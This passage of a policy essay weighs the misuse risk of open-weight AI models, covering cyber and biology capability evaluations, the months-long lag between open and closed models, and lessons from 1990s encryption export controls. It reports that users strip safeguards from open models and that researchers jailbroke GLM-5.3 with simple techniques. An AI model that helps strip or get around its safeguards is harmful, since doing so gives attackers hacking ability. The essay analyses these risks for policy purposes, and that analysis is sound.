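This is a better test than checking whether an unmodified model refuses harmful requests, and other developers should copy it. It makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to rival open models than it was, because OpenAI gave malicious training only to its own model. Other flaws make gpt-oss look safer than it was, since the training data were limited, the tools were simple and most of the tests used harmless substitutes for dangerous work. OpenAI was also judging its own product. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told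 the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that such tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

The larger problem is that the conclusion about gpt-oss is old and can't safely be assumed to hold for newer, more capable open-weight models. OpenAI had already treated one of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology in July 2025. By June 2026, an open-weight model had reached a level close to that of a more recent OpenAI model. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2 had overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

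CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models it tested, but less often than other Chinese models. It recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but didn't check whether the answers were right. Governments would learn much more from a repeat of the laboratory trial that used an open model from 2026 and enough participants to detect a moderate effect.

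### Cyberattacks

The evidence on hacking is more recent and more worrying. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3 in the days before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests.

The first used 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model had to turn each flaw into an attack that ran code of the attacker's choice on the target machine, with partial credit for progress. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open model for this work, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never fully succeeded in 41 attempts, while the leading American models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average.

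The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about twenty machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two best closed models had done so in six and seven attempts out of ten.

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone tells it to and gives it initial access to the network. The test simulation was easier than most real targets in several respects. It had no human defenders or defensive software, the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, and the designers had built in a route to the goal.

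One success in ten is also more useful than it seems to an attacker who can keep trying. If the true rate were 10% and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. However, ten trials are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and each failure on a live network might alert the defenders. Wallace and colleagues made a similar point about gpt-oss. Someone searching a private copy of some code for flaws may be able to make hundreds of attempts, but needing that many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on another organisation's system.

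How much danger the release of Kimi K3 added depends heavily on what criminals could already use. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. If the safeguards work, a criminal cannot get the performance that reached step 28.5. The best alternative would have been GLM-5.2, so publishing Kimi K3 moved that criminal from step 11 to step 17. If criminals can routinely get around the safeguards on closed models, they already had something better than Kimi K3, and its release added little danger. Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still succeed at a high rate, which supports the second view. But a closed developer can also notice the attempt and close the account, which supports the first. Both sides of the argument often quote the gap between open and closed models, but it cannot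 settle the matter without an estimate of how well the closed models' safeguards hold.

Open-weight models appear to be getting better at network attacks, though how much each one improves is less clear. In August 2025, OpenAI's modified gpt-oss failed every simulated network attack unless it received hints. Less than a year later, an open-weight model could finish one unaided. The simulations differed, so the results are not strictly comparable, but the low marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 should be reassessed. The Kimi K3 results also fit the worry about small increments, since each new model can look only modestly better than the last. According to The Decoder, UK AISI warned that the cyber capabilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

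### Safeguards and recorded incidents

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks in these tests. GLM-5.2's safeguards worked somewhat better. It refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, and public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten attack-development tasks without stating a malicious purpose. Such compliance is hard to fix by training alone, because people who defend software also need to know whether a flaw is exploitable.

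Because users can remove the refusals from open weights, CAISI describes these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that users had altered to remove the safeguards. That figure shows how common the practice is, but not how capable the altered models are or what people do with them. Developers are looking for training methods that make the safeguards harder to remove.

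Only one person needs to alter a released model, since others can download the altered copy. For the largest models, though, Tse and colleagues think the danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and retraining such a model takes substantial computing power and expertise. This makes a lone attacker with a frontier model at home less plausible, at least until somebody offers an altered copy as an online service or smaller models catch up.

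Recorded harm from open-weight models is concentrated in sexual imagery. Kapoor and colleagues cite incidents of this kind. Casper also reports that, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse material, offenders still prefer open models for producing such images because the models run offline, where detection is unlikely. There is no reliable total for these cases.

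The case for restriction rests on the risk of mass-casualty biological attacks and catastrophic cyberattacks. Nobody appears to have publicly traced either kind of attack to an open-weight model.

That zero is weaker evidence about lesser crimes than about disasters. Closed developers can report the abuse they catch, while open-weight developers rarely see any, so public records will tend to include more cases involving closed models even if criminals use both equally. A fraud or a minor break-in that relied on an open model could easily leave no sign of the model's use. An engineered epidemic would be much harder to miss, although investigators might never learn whether a model had helped, or which one.

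## How long can restriction hold back a capability, and what does it cost?

By most of the recent measurements, open-weight models match the best closed ones after three to ten months, so withholding a dangerous model does not delay the spread of its capabilities for long. Whether such a short delay is worthwhile depends on what governments must do to secure it and how defenders use the time.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

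A policy with a frontier target covers the best AI systems in the world at a given date. A policy with a fixed-capability target covers any system that has a given level of ability, such as being able to help a novice to engineer smallpox. The distinction comes from *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) by Helen Toner, who works at CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

Training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, but reaching a level that somebody has already reached keeps getting cheaper. Chips improve, training methods improve, and latecomers know that the thing can be done and roughly how. Suppose the first developer to reach some level spends C, and the cost then falls by a factor of f each year. After t years it is

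C / f^t

If a capability initially costs $500 million to develop and that cost falls threefold each year (both figures are invented), it will cost about $56 million after two years, $6 million after four and $0.7 million after six. A regulator that only had to watch a handful of companies at the start would then have to watch everyone who can raise $0.7 million.

The cost of using a given ability falls too. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared two models' prices on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025, cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28.

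Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept falling. Inspectors could begin by tracking large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually anyone with a big enough plot of land would be a suspect, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. She thinks AI is developing this way, though nuclear technology did not. By her account, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

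Export controls on chips can therefore plausibly limit how many groups assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model, but they cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

Toner grants that using the newest models to defend against attackers with older ones will work to some extent in some cases, which suggests that the risk of misuse depends partly on how capable the newest models are. But somebody still has to build the better defences and get them into every hospital and power station, and until then an old model is as dangerous there as when it was new.

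### The adaptation buffer

Toner accepts most of the argument for restriction, including that a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people, but she rejects its conclusion that the capability should be indefinitely kept from spreading. She would rather treat the period before it spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

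Developers and governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying its end with limited, targeted measures, such as keeping new frontier models private so that open equivalents follow only after a lag. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting a dangerous capability before any model has it, so that the buffer starts earlier. Trials that measure how much a model helps novices with biology can inform these forecasts. Toner thought in 2025 that researchers could already forecast that models would help people create known pathogens, and that the buffer for that danger had therefore begun.

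Much of what she would do with the time needs no AI. Her examples include helping critical infrastructure operators change their security practices, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and planning how an economy would recover from a large cyberattack. She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field.

Toner acknowledges that this could fail. The buffer may be too short, the adaptations may be too hard, or someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She is pessimistic about our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic upheaval and international crises.

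Something close to that last possibility happened in 2026. According to its notes on *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, and made every improvement through further training. The new model scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting security flaws, and Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than expected. The releases were about two months apart. A buffer estimated from what a published model can do today may therefore be too long, although few people have the resources to repeat Z.ai's training.

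Toner's criticism of nonproliferation also excludes loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction. Societies have long adapted to dangerous tools in bad hands, but they have never lived with machines more capable than people. Those who mainly fear loss of control are concerned with the most advanced systems, and her criticism does not apply to them.

### Measurements of the lag

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average three months, or about 7 points on this index, behind the best closed ones. Edwards and Emberson (2026) repeated the comparison in May in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* and found a gap of four months and 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

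A change from three months to four is too small to show that open models are falling behind, and the scores are imprecise. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. The top of that range was almost level with the score of the best closed model that month.

A general index may also be a poor guide to a particular danger such as hacking. UK AISI tested hacking with 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and with longer attacks on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. On the long network attack it did about as well as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind. CAISI, the American institute, found GLM-5.2 similar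 in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which supports the four-month figure.

UK AISI is less confident in its network result because it comes from few simulations. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may slightly overstate how far behind they were.

The Decoder reports a similar result from Lyptus Research, which tested models on 291 hacking tasks and rated each model by how long a human would need for the hardest tasks it could handle. Open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones. The length of task that the best models could handle had also doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best open model could handle tasks roughly half as long as the best closed model could.

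As of October 2026, Epoch put open models' lag in hacking at six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, then the best open model, scored 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 (March), 162 for GPT-5.5 (April) and 165 for Claude Mythos Preview (April). Much of the difference from UK AISI's shorter estimate comes from the end date each used. Epoch counted back from October, while UK AISI counted from one release to the next. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so by UK AISI's method the lag was about five months.

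Open models trail closed models by less on public tests than on private ones. Across seventeen benchmarks covering many skills, the gap in 2026 was roughly four to six months when the questions were public and eight to ten months when they were private. Developers may be training towards the public tests, or failing to keep the questions out of their training data. Part of the difference could instead come from faulty testing, since testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host makes a model look worse than it is.

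The delay that matters for a lone attacker is the time until a capability runs on hardware an individual can own. According to the summary of an August 2025 study in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, this takes a year or less after the capability appears in frontier models. That figure is for general performance, and nobody seems to have published an equivalent for hacking or biology.

### Unreleased models and distillation

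All these measurements start from the day a closed model becomes known, but the company may already have been using it for months. If a developer keeps a model to itself for three months before announcing it, and an open equivalent follows five months after the announcement, outsiders will record a gap of five months when the true gap is eight.

The time during which a developer keeps a model secret doesn't help anyone else prepare unless the developer warns people or lets defenders use the model. It also increases the developer's own advantage. A long secret lead should therefore worry people who fear concentrated power, and it should do little to reassure people who fear misuse.

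Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, can make a capability harder to restrict. The answers provide worked solutions to problems that the weaker model would otherwise have to solve by trial and error, which can save a great deal of computing power. Any model with a public API is therefore a possible source of training data for its developer's competitors.

People disagree about how completely distillation closes the gap. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true a few months earlier but is no longer always true, and gives the hacking ability of GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. The Decoder suggested that distillation might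 explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than the leading American models. If the American models mostly refused to write attacks, there would be few such answers to copy, but this explanation remains a guess.

Preventing distillation would probably lengthen the lag but not make it permanent. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 better at finding flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, which a developer can do without access to anyone else's model.

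### How long the lead of April 2026 lasted

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing. UK AISI says this model and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend. The table adds each measured lag to the announcement date.

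| Measured lag | Length | When an open model should match Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| General index, May 2026 | 4 months | August 2026 |
| Hacking, UK AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Hacking, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months | October to November 2026 |
| Hacking, UK AISI, for 2025 models | 6–10 months | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| Private benchmarks, 2026 | 8–10 months | December 2026 to February 2027 |

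There was good reason to expect a longer wait. UK AISI warned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat the April jump. If open developers had kept to the old trend instead, they would have needed about seven months more than the usual four to seven, and would have caught up between March and June 2027.

Open developers caught up faster than that. Kimi K3, in July, was still well short of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 followed in August, and Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded for Anthropic that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, which supports both its decision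 to restrict its own model and its complaints about a competitor. In October, however, Epoch still scored GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview. But Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, showed that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 in computing.

The clearest match came from Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, five months after Anthropic's Mythos 5 and seven after Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro equalled Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones, though neither model completed the hardest. The result covers attacks on networks and may not extend to writing exploits. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately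 reduced that ability before release.

An open-weight model had matched the April jump by November on at least one important kind of attack, and a less exact match had arrived in August. The restriction and Anthropic's technical lead together gave defenders about five to seven months, but it is unclear how much of that came from the restriction. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, there would have been no delay. If it had instead sold ordinary access through an API with good safeguards, open developers might have caught up at about the same time, or somewhat sooner if they could distil the model.

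### Why lasting restriction becomes more intrusive

A government that wanted five years instead of five months would have to do much more. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2026), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call the measures it would need "extraordinary". Kapoor also led the 2024 work on marginal risk. They treat extraordinariness as a matter of degree and give it three marks:

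1. The intervention is precautionary, acting on expected harm before anyone has demonstrated it, especially where a less restrictive remedy exists.
2. It limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might use.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

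A measure with more of these marks should have a stronger justification. Narayanan and Kapoor place voluntary testing before release low on the scale and regard export controls on chips as modest. A licensing system that let officials decide which models anyone may publish would be near the top.

They expect enforcement to move up this scale because AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, a material that is hard to make and hard to do without. The main techniques are widely known, and rivals can match the most advanced models within months. If chip controls failed to stop a capability from spreading, a government still determined to stop it would have to restrict open weights, then API access to capable models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. It would have to repeat this for the next powerful digital technology. They ask anyone who proposes such controls to say in advance how far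 they would go.

That is a fair demand, but the escalation isn't inevitable, because legislatures can also narrow a measure. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The pressure to escalate comes mostly from trying to deny access permanently, and a government that wants only a few months' delay can stop when those months are over.

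The American government also has limited power over Z.ai and Moonshot because they are Chinese companies. It can limit their supply of chips but cannot tell them what to publish. A ban on Americans using their models would do little to stop attackers, as Amodei argued, and law-abiding users would lose the low prices that UK AISI recorded.

### What a short delay is worth

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that modest measures could give defenders useful time, and Toner supports some delay for the same reason. She has found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two. She reads Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as wanting permanent denial, but they describe nonproliferation as a way to buy time. The disagreement is therefore smaller in practice than it appears in public, although a year or two is still much longer than the lags of 2026.

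The case for delay is that attackers adapt faster than defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open releases, who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Even a few months' delay matters to an organisation that must test each patch before installing it.

Most of the benefit of delaying access to a capability comes from preparing during the delay. Suppose free access brings a 1% chance of disaster each year. A six-month delay without preparation gives a one-time reduction in risk of about half a percentage point. If defenders use those months to halve the annual risk, they remove another half point every year after that.

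Some people doubt that even the delay of 2026 achieved much. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that publishing Mythos Preview's weights in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster, because little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. By the end of October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks, he mostly stood by this, though nervously. His evidence cannot settle whether the delay helped, because the Glasswing partners had already been finding flaws for nearly five months when GLM-5.3 appeared. A quiet September could equally mean that this head start worked or that it was unnecessary.

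Narayanan and Kapoor want the effort to go into resilience instead, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from an attack. They admit that governments have done little about it. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies and companies, while a restriction may need only one order from the president. This is a serious weakness in their alternative, because rejecting restrictions will not speed up a government that is too disorganised to build defences.

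In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this kind of preparation adaptation, and define it as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. Adaptation can avoid the harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage afterwards. For an attack on a hospital's computers, that could mean deterring the attacker with the threat of prosecution, repairing the flaw before anyone exploits it, and keeping backups so that treatment can continue. Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, which become harder to maintain as the number of capable developers grows and which block good uses along with bad ones.

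These measures take very different amounts of time. A software company can repair a known flaw in days, and a hospital can improve its backups within a few months. Replacing old control systems in a power network, or building the capacity to make vaccines quickly, takes years. A buffer of five to seven months is long enough for the faster measures, but governments would have to begin the slower ones based on a forecast, well before any model had the capability.

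## What did the 1990s fight over encryption controls show?

The United States has tried before to slow the spread of a capability that people could copy as a file. Until 2000 it restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Officials feared that terrorists, criminals and hostile governments would use it to hide their communications. Opponents of the controls worried about a state that could read everybody's messages. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, by Jarvis and Martin, quotes the programmer Philip Zimmermann, who warned the Senate in 1996 that if bad people won an election and inherited technology that let them watch the opposition's every move, "It could very well be the last government we ever elect."

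The opponents of control largely won, and some people who object to restrictions on AI now cite the episode as a precedent.

### Key length and the 40-bit limit

For much of the twentieth century, governments had strong encryption almost to themselves. In 1976 the researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that let people communicate in secret without first meeting to agree on a key. By the 1980s companies wanted encryption for their own networks. US law still classed it as a munition, so American companies generally needed a licence from the State Department to sell it abroad, though they could sell any encryption at home.

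The main exception for ordinary software, dating from 1992, covered keys of up to 40 bits. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study Congress ordered, found no specific analytical basis for that figure and described it as probably a political compromise.

A key is a string of ones and zeros. An eavesdropper with no better method must try one key after another until the message makes sense. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the eavesdropper's work but adds almost none for the user. On average, the right key turns up halfway through the search.

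In March 1997 William Crowell, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, gave Congress estimates of how long it would take to find encryption keys of different lengths. Crowell (1997), in *Prepared Statement of William P. Crowell*, started from the case of a Berkeley student who had found a 40-bit key with 250 workstations. The table compares his average times with those for a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had built by July 1998. The last column assumes that the machine could test keys of any length at the 88 billion a second that EFF reported.

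| Key length | Possible keys | 250 workstations | EFF's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 5.5 hours | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 41 years | 4.7 days |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 11,000 years | 3.3 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 trillion trillion | 690 million years | 218,000 years |
| 128 bits | 340 trillion trillion trillion | 13 trillion times the age of the universe | 4 billion times the age of the universe |

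Keys of 56 bits mattered because the government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES) used them. EFF's machine, which cost less than $250,000, found a DES key in 56 hours after searching about a quarter of the possibilities. According to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (1998), the group built it to rebut official claims that decrypting a single message would take months on computers costing millions of dollars. Crowell's figure of 41 years was correct for 250 workstations, but purpose-built hardware was much faster.

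More importantly, though, Crowell was right when he told Congress that the argument over guessing keys was a distraction because nobody could guess a 128-bit key. If police wanted to read messages encrypted with keys that long, they would need some other method.

### PGP

Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files, in 1991. He had hurried to finish it because a Senate bill, which never passed, called on communications companies to ensure the government could obtain the readable text of messages. He said he shared the program only with other Americans, but copies soon reached the rest of the world. Officials regarded posting such software on the internet as exporting it, and the Customs Service opened a formal investigation in 1993.

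Prosecutors dropped the case on 11 January 1996, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). They gave no reason. The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* adds that the prosecutor stressed that the law had not changed, so the next person to publish such a program could expect the same trouble.

The controls completely failed to keep PGP inside the United States, but few people used the program. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI, told Jarvis and Martin that it was far too hard for the average person. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, said the agency knew that criminals could write their own encryption and was not very worried. He said it would gladly have accepted that in return for a guarantee that no company making more than $10 million a year would write encryption, because it expected amateurs and small firms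 to make mistakes it could exploit. The NSA was more worried about encryption that might come built into everybody's software.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed to give the public strong encryption and keep a way in for the police. The Clipper chip, meant first for telephones, used an NSA cipher called Skipjack with an 80-bit key. Its method was key escrow, in which the government holds a copy of the key, and Blaze, in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes the design:

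1. Each chip had its own permanent key. The government kept a copy in two halves, one at the Treasury and one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so that neither agency could listen alone.
2. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a fresh session key. Before talking, each chip sent a Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the session key encrypted with the chip's permanent key, the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum.
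3. The receiving chip tested the checksum and refused to proceed if it was wrong.
4. Agents with legal authority could record the call, read the serial number, obtain both halves of the permanent key, recover the session key and listen.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found the flaw in the third step and published it as *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994). The receiving chip could check whether the checksum fitted, but not whether the field held anything that agents could use. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so about one random field in 65,536 would pass. A computer could try random fields until one passed, and its user could then encrypt messages with the full strength of Skipjack while sending a field that was useless to agents.

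NIST (1994) replied that the system still met its basic aim of combining secure communication with lawful wiretaps, and that private users could choose whether to adopt it. Most users would never have bothered to cheat, but serious criminals, who were the reason for the scheme, were the most likely to do so. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code whose keys the government held.

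In *Doomed to Repeat History?*, a history by advocates of strong encryption, Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) call Blaze's discovery the final blow to the chip. But the policy outlived the chip, and until 1997 the government kept proposing versions in which private companies would hold the keys. Jarvis and Martin interviewed people from both sides of the dispute and concluded that industry ended the policy by arguing that foreigners would never buy products the American government could open. The timing favours their account over one that credits Blaze, but they interviewed only eleven of the 55 people they approached, and one of the eleven, a former NSA technical director, gave most of the credit to the courts.

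The US government used its export rules on encryption as a bargaining tool. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered companies permission to export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to add a way to recover keys. Licences would last six months at a time, and companies that made too little progress could lose them. Many firms built a single product for all markets, so the export rules also gave officials influence over what Americans could buy. The National Research Council listed such influence over commercial products as one of the controls' two main purposes. People who fear gatekeepers can cite this as a solid example of officials using a restriction for another purpose after justifying it as a way to prevent misuse.

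### Code as speech, and the end of the controls

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, noticed that the government let people export hash functions, which check whether data has changed, but not encryption. He wrote a short program called Snuffle that turned a hash function into an encryption system. After trying for several years to get permission to publish it, he sued in 1995 with support from the Electronic Frontier Foundation. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment. She found that requiring a license before publication was an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because officials faced no deadline or court review.

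The engineer Phil Karn had less success. The State Department let him export a book that contained encryption programs but not a disk with the same code. The book had already sold more than 1,500 copies overseas. A judge in Washington dismissed his case as a political question. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, these cases generally depended on whether the court saw code as mainly expressive or mainly functional.

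In November 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with civilian and military uses. Exporters still needed licences, and Patel found the new rules "even less friendly to speech" than the old ones. In September 1998, two months after EFF's machine broke DES, the government let companies export 56-bit products without a licence or a plan for recovering keys. By then a bill to loosen the controls much further was gaining sponsors in the House of Representatives, who would eventually make up a majority of its members. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed exports of encryption of any strength to almost all non-government users and exempted source code that anyone could freely obtain.

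### Whether the controls delayed anyone

The National Research Council understood the controls as a way to delay the spread of encryption, which officials never expected to stop for good. It judged that they had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide. Over half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and very few foreign companies sold general software with encryption built in. When American firms left encryption out or weakened it, most foreign customers went without strong encryption.

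Critics replied that encryption was already everywhere. One security company had listed 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The council looked at brochures for some of the foreign products and found many of the products unsound. A British product accepted a one-character key, and an Israeli one accepted an empty key. The council had no reason to think that comparable American products were better on average.

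A stronger objection is that Americans could legally use any encryption they wanted, and most didn't use it either. Some of the low use abroad must therefore have come from lack of interest. The council thought export controls and lack of interest both contributed, but did not estimate how much each did. It also noted that major powers made their own codes, which American export rules could not affect.

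The NSA's own account is similar but more alarmed. In *Statement for the Record* (McNamara, 1999), which opposed a bill to lift the controls, the agency's deputy director, Barbara McNamara, said that many of the world's communications were still unencrypted and that the NSA depended on this. She said the controls also helped the agency because reviewing products before export showed it what companies were selling, to whom and for what purpose. She warned that the bill would make the NSA's work "difficult, if not impossible". The agency had a strong incentive to exaggerate, and the evidence needed to check her warning was secret.

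Events after 2000 don't settle the dispute either. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe a decade-long NSA effort to get around common internet encryption by breaking it, by working with technology companies and, according to *The New York Times*, by planting a weakness in an international standard. Because the agency had found other ways in, we can't tell from the years after decontrol what would have happened if it had lost access. Baker still maintains that the NSA was right about the dangers and that the public is only beginning to feel them. Denning, who had supported Clipper, now says the FBI was not having much trouble with encryption at the time.

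The controls probably did buy some years of easier eavesdropping, mostly on people who used whatever came with their software.

### The cost to lawful users

That delay immediately left lawful users less secure. Netscape, then a leading maker of web browsers, sold a version with strong encryption in shops but offered a weaker one online, because foreigners could download it. Downloading was more convenient, so more Americans used the weak version. Microsoft shipped one version of Windows worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module, which American customers could replace but often would not. Meanwhile, 40-bit keys were becoming easier to break. In 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Within months an MIT student had done the same with one $83,000 machine.

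Another harm from the export controls came to light only in 2015. The old rules had also limited the numbers that programs use to exchange keys to 512 bits. That is far weaker than it sounds, because an attacker can solve a mathematical problem instead of trying every value. Programmers had built export-grade options into web software, and many servers and devices still had them fifteen years after the rules changed.

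In the FREAK attack, someone between a browser and a website tricks them into using the old 512-bit keys, breaks the key within hours and can then steal passwords. Kehl and colleagues report that it affected Android and Apple devices and hundreds of thousands of websites, perhaps millions. The Logjam attack followed two months later and exploits a similar leftover in another method of exchanging keys. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues report in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that after a week of computing on one commonly used 512-bit number, they could almost immediately break connections that relied on it.

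Kehl and colleagues attribute both flaws directly to splitting products into domestic and export versions. That is a little too simple, since the software industry had fifteen years to delete the weak option. But repealing the rule, which regulators could do in a day, could not remove that option from existing software.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

In *The Crypto Wars Are Back, This Time Over AI Models*, the security company Corgea compares restrictions on AI to the 1990s encryption controls. It argues that in both cases the capability spreads anyway and the restriction binds law-abiding people first. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, by a security practitioner, also likens the treatment of AI in 2026 to the old treatment of cryptography. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang took weapons nonproliferation as their precedent and arrived at nearly the opposite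 policy from Corgea's.

The 1990s fight over encryption controls is good evidence that controls on copyable software don't fully stop it from spreading, and that they can leave lawful users with weaker products. It provides little evidence that a technology with strong offensive uses is safe to spread, because encryption had few such uses. The precedent's relevance to AI depends on which features the two technologies share.

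The encryption precedent fits open-weight models far better than closed ones. Published weights are as easy to copy as PGP was, but an owner can still guard weights that nobody has published or stolen. A competent programmer can write an encryption program from a description in a book, but a description of a model is not enough to reproduce it. Printing a trillion-parameter model's weights at 5,000 numbers a page would take 200 million pages. Corgea concedes that a model people use through its developer's service has a chokepoint that encryption never had, and a US order in 2026 did briefly cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models.

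The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of some closed models but, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out, excluded weights that a developer had made public. The Commerce Department treated published encryption code in much the same way in 2000. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open-source models would probably be porous and ineffective, as the controls on PGP were.

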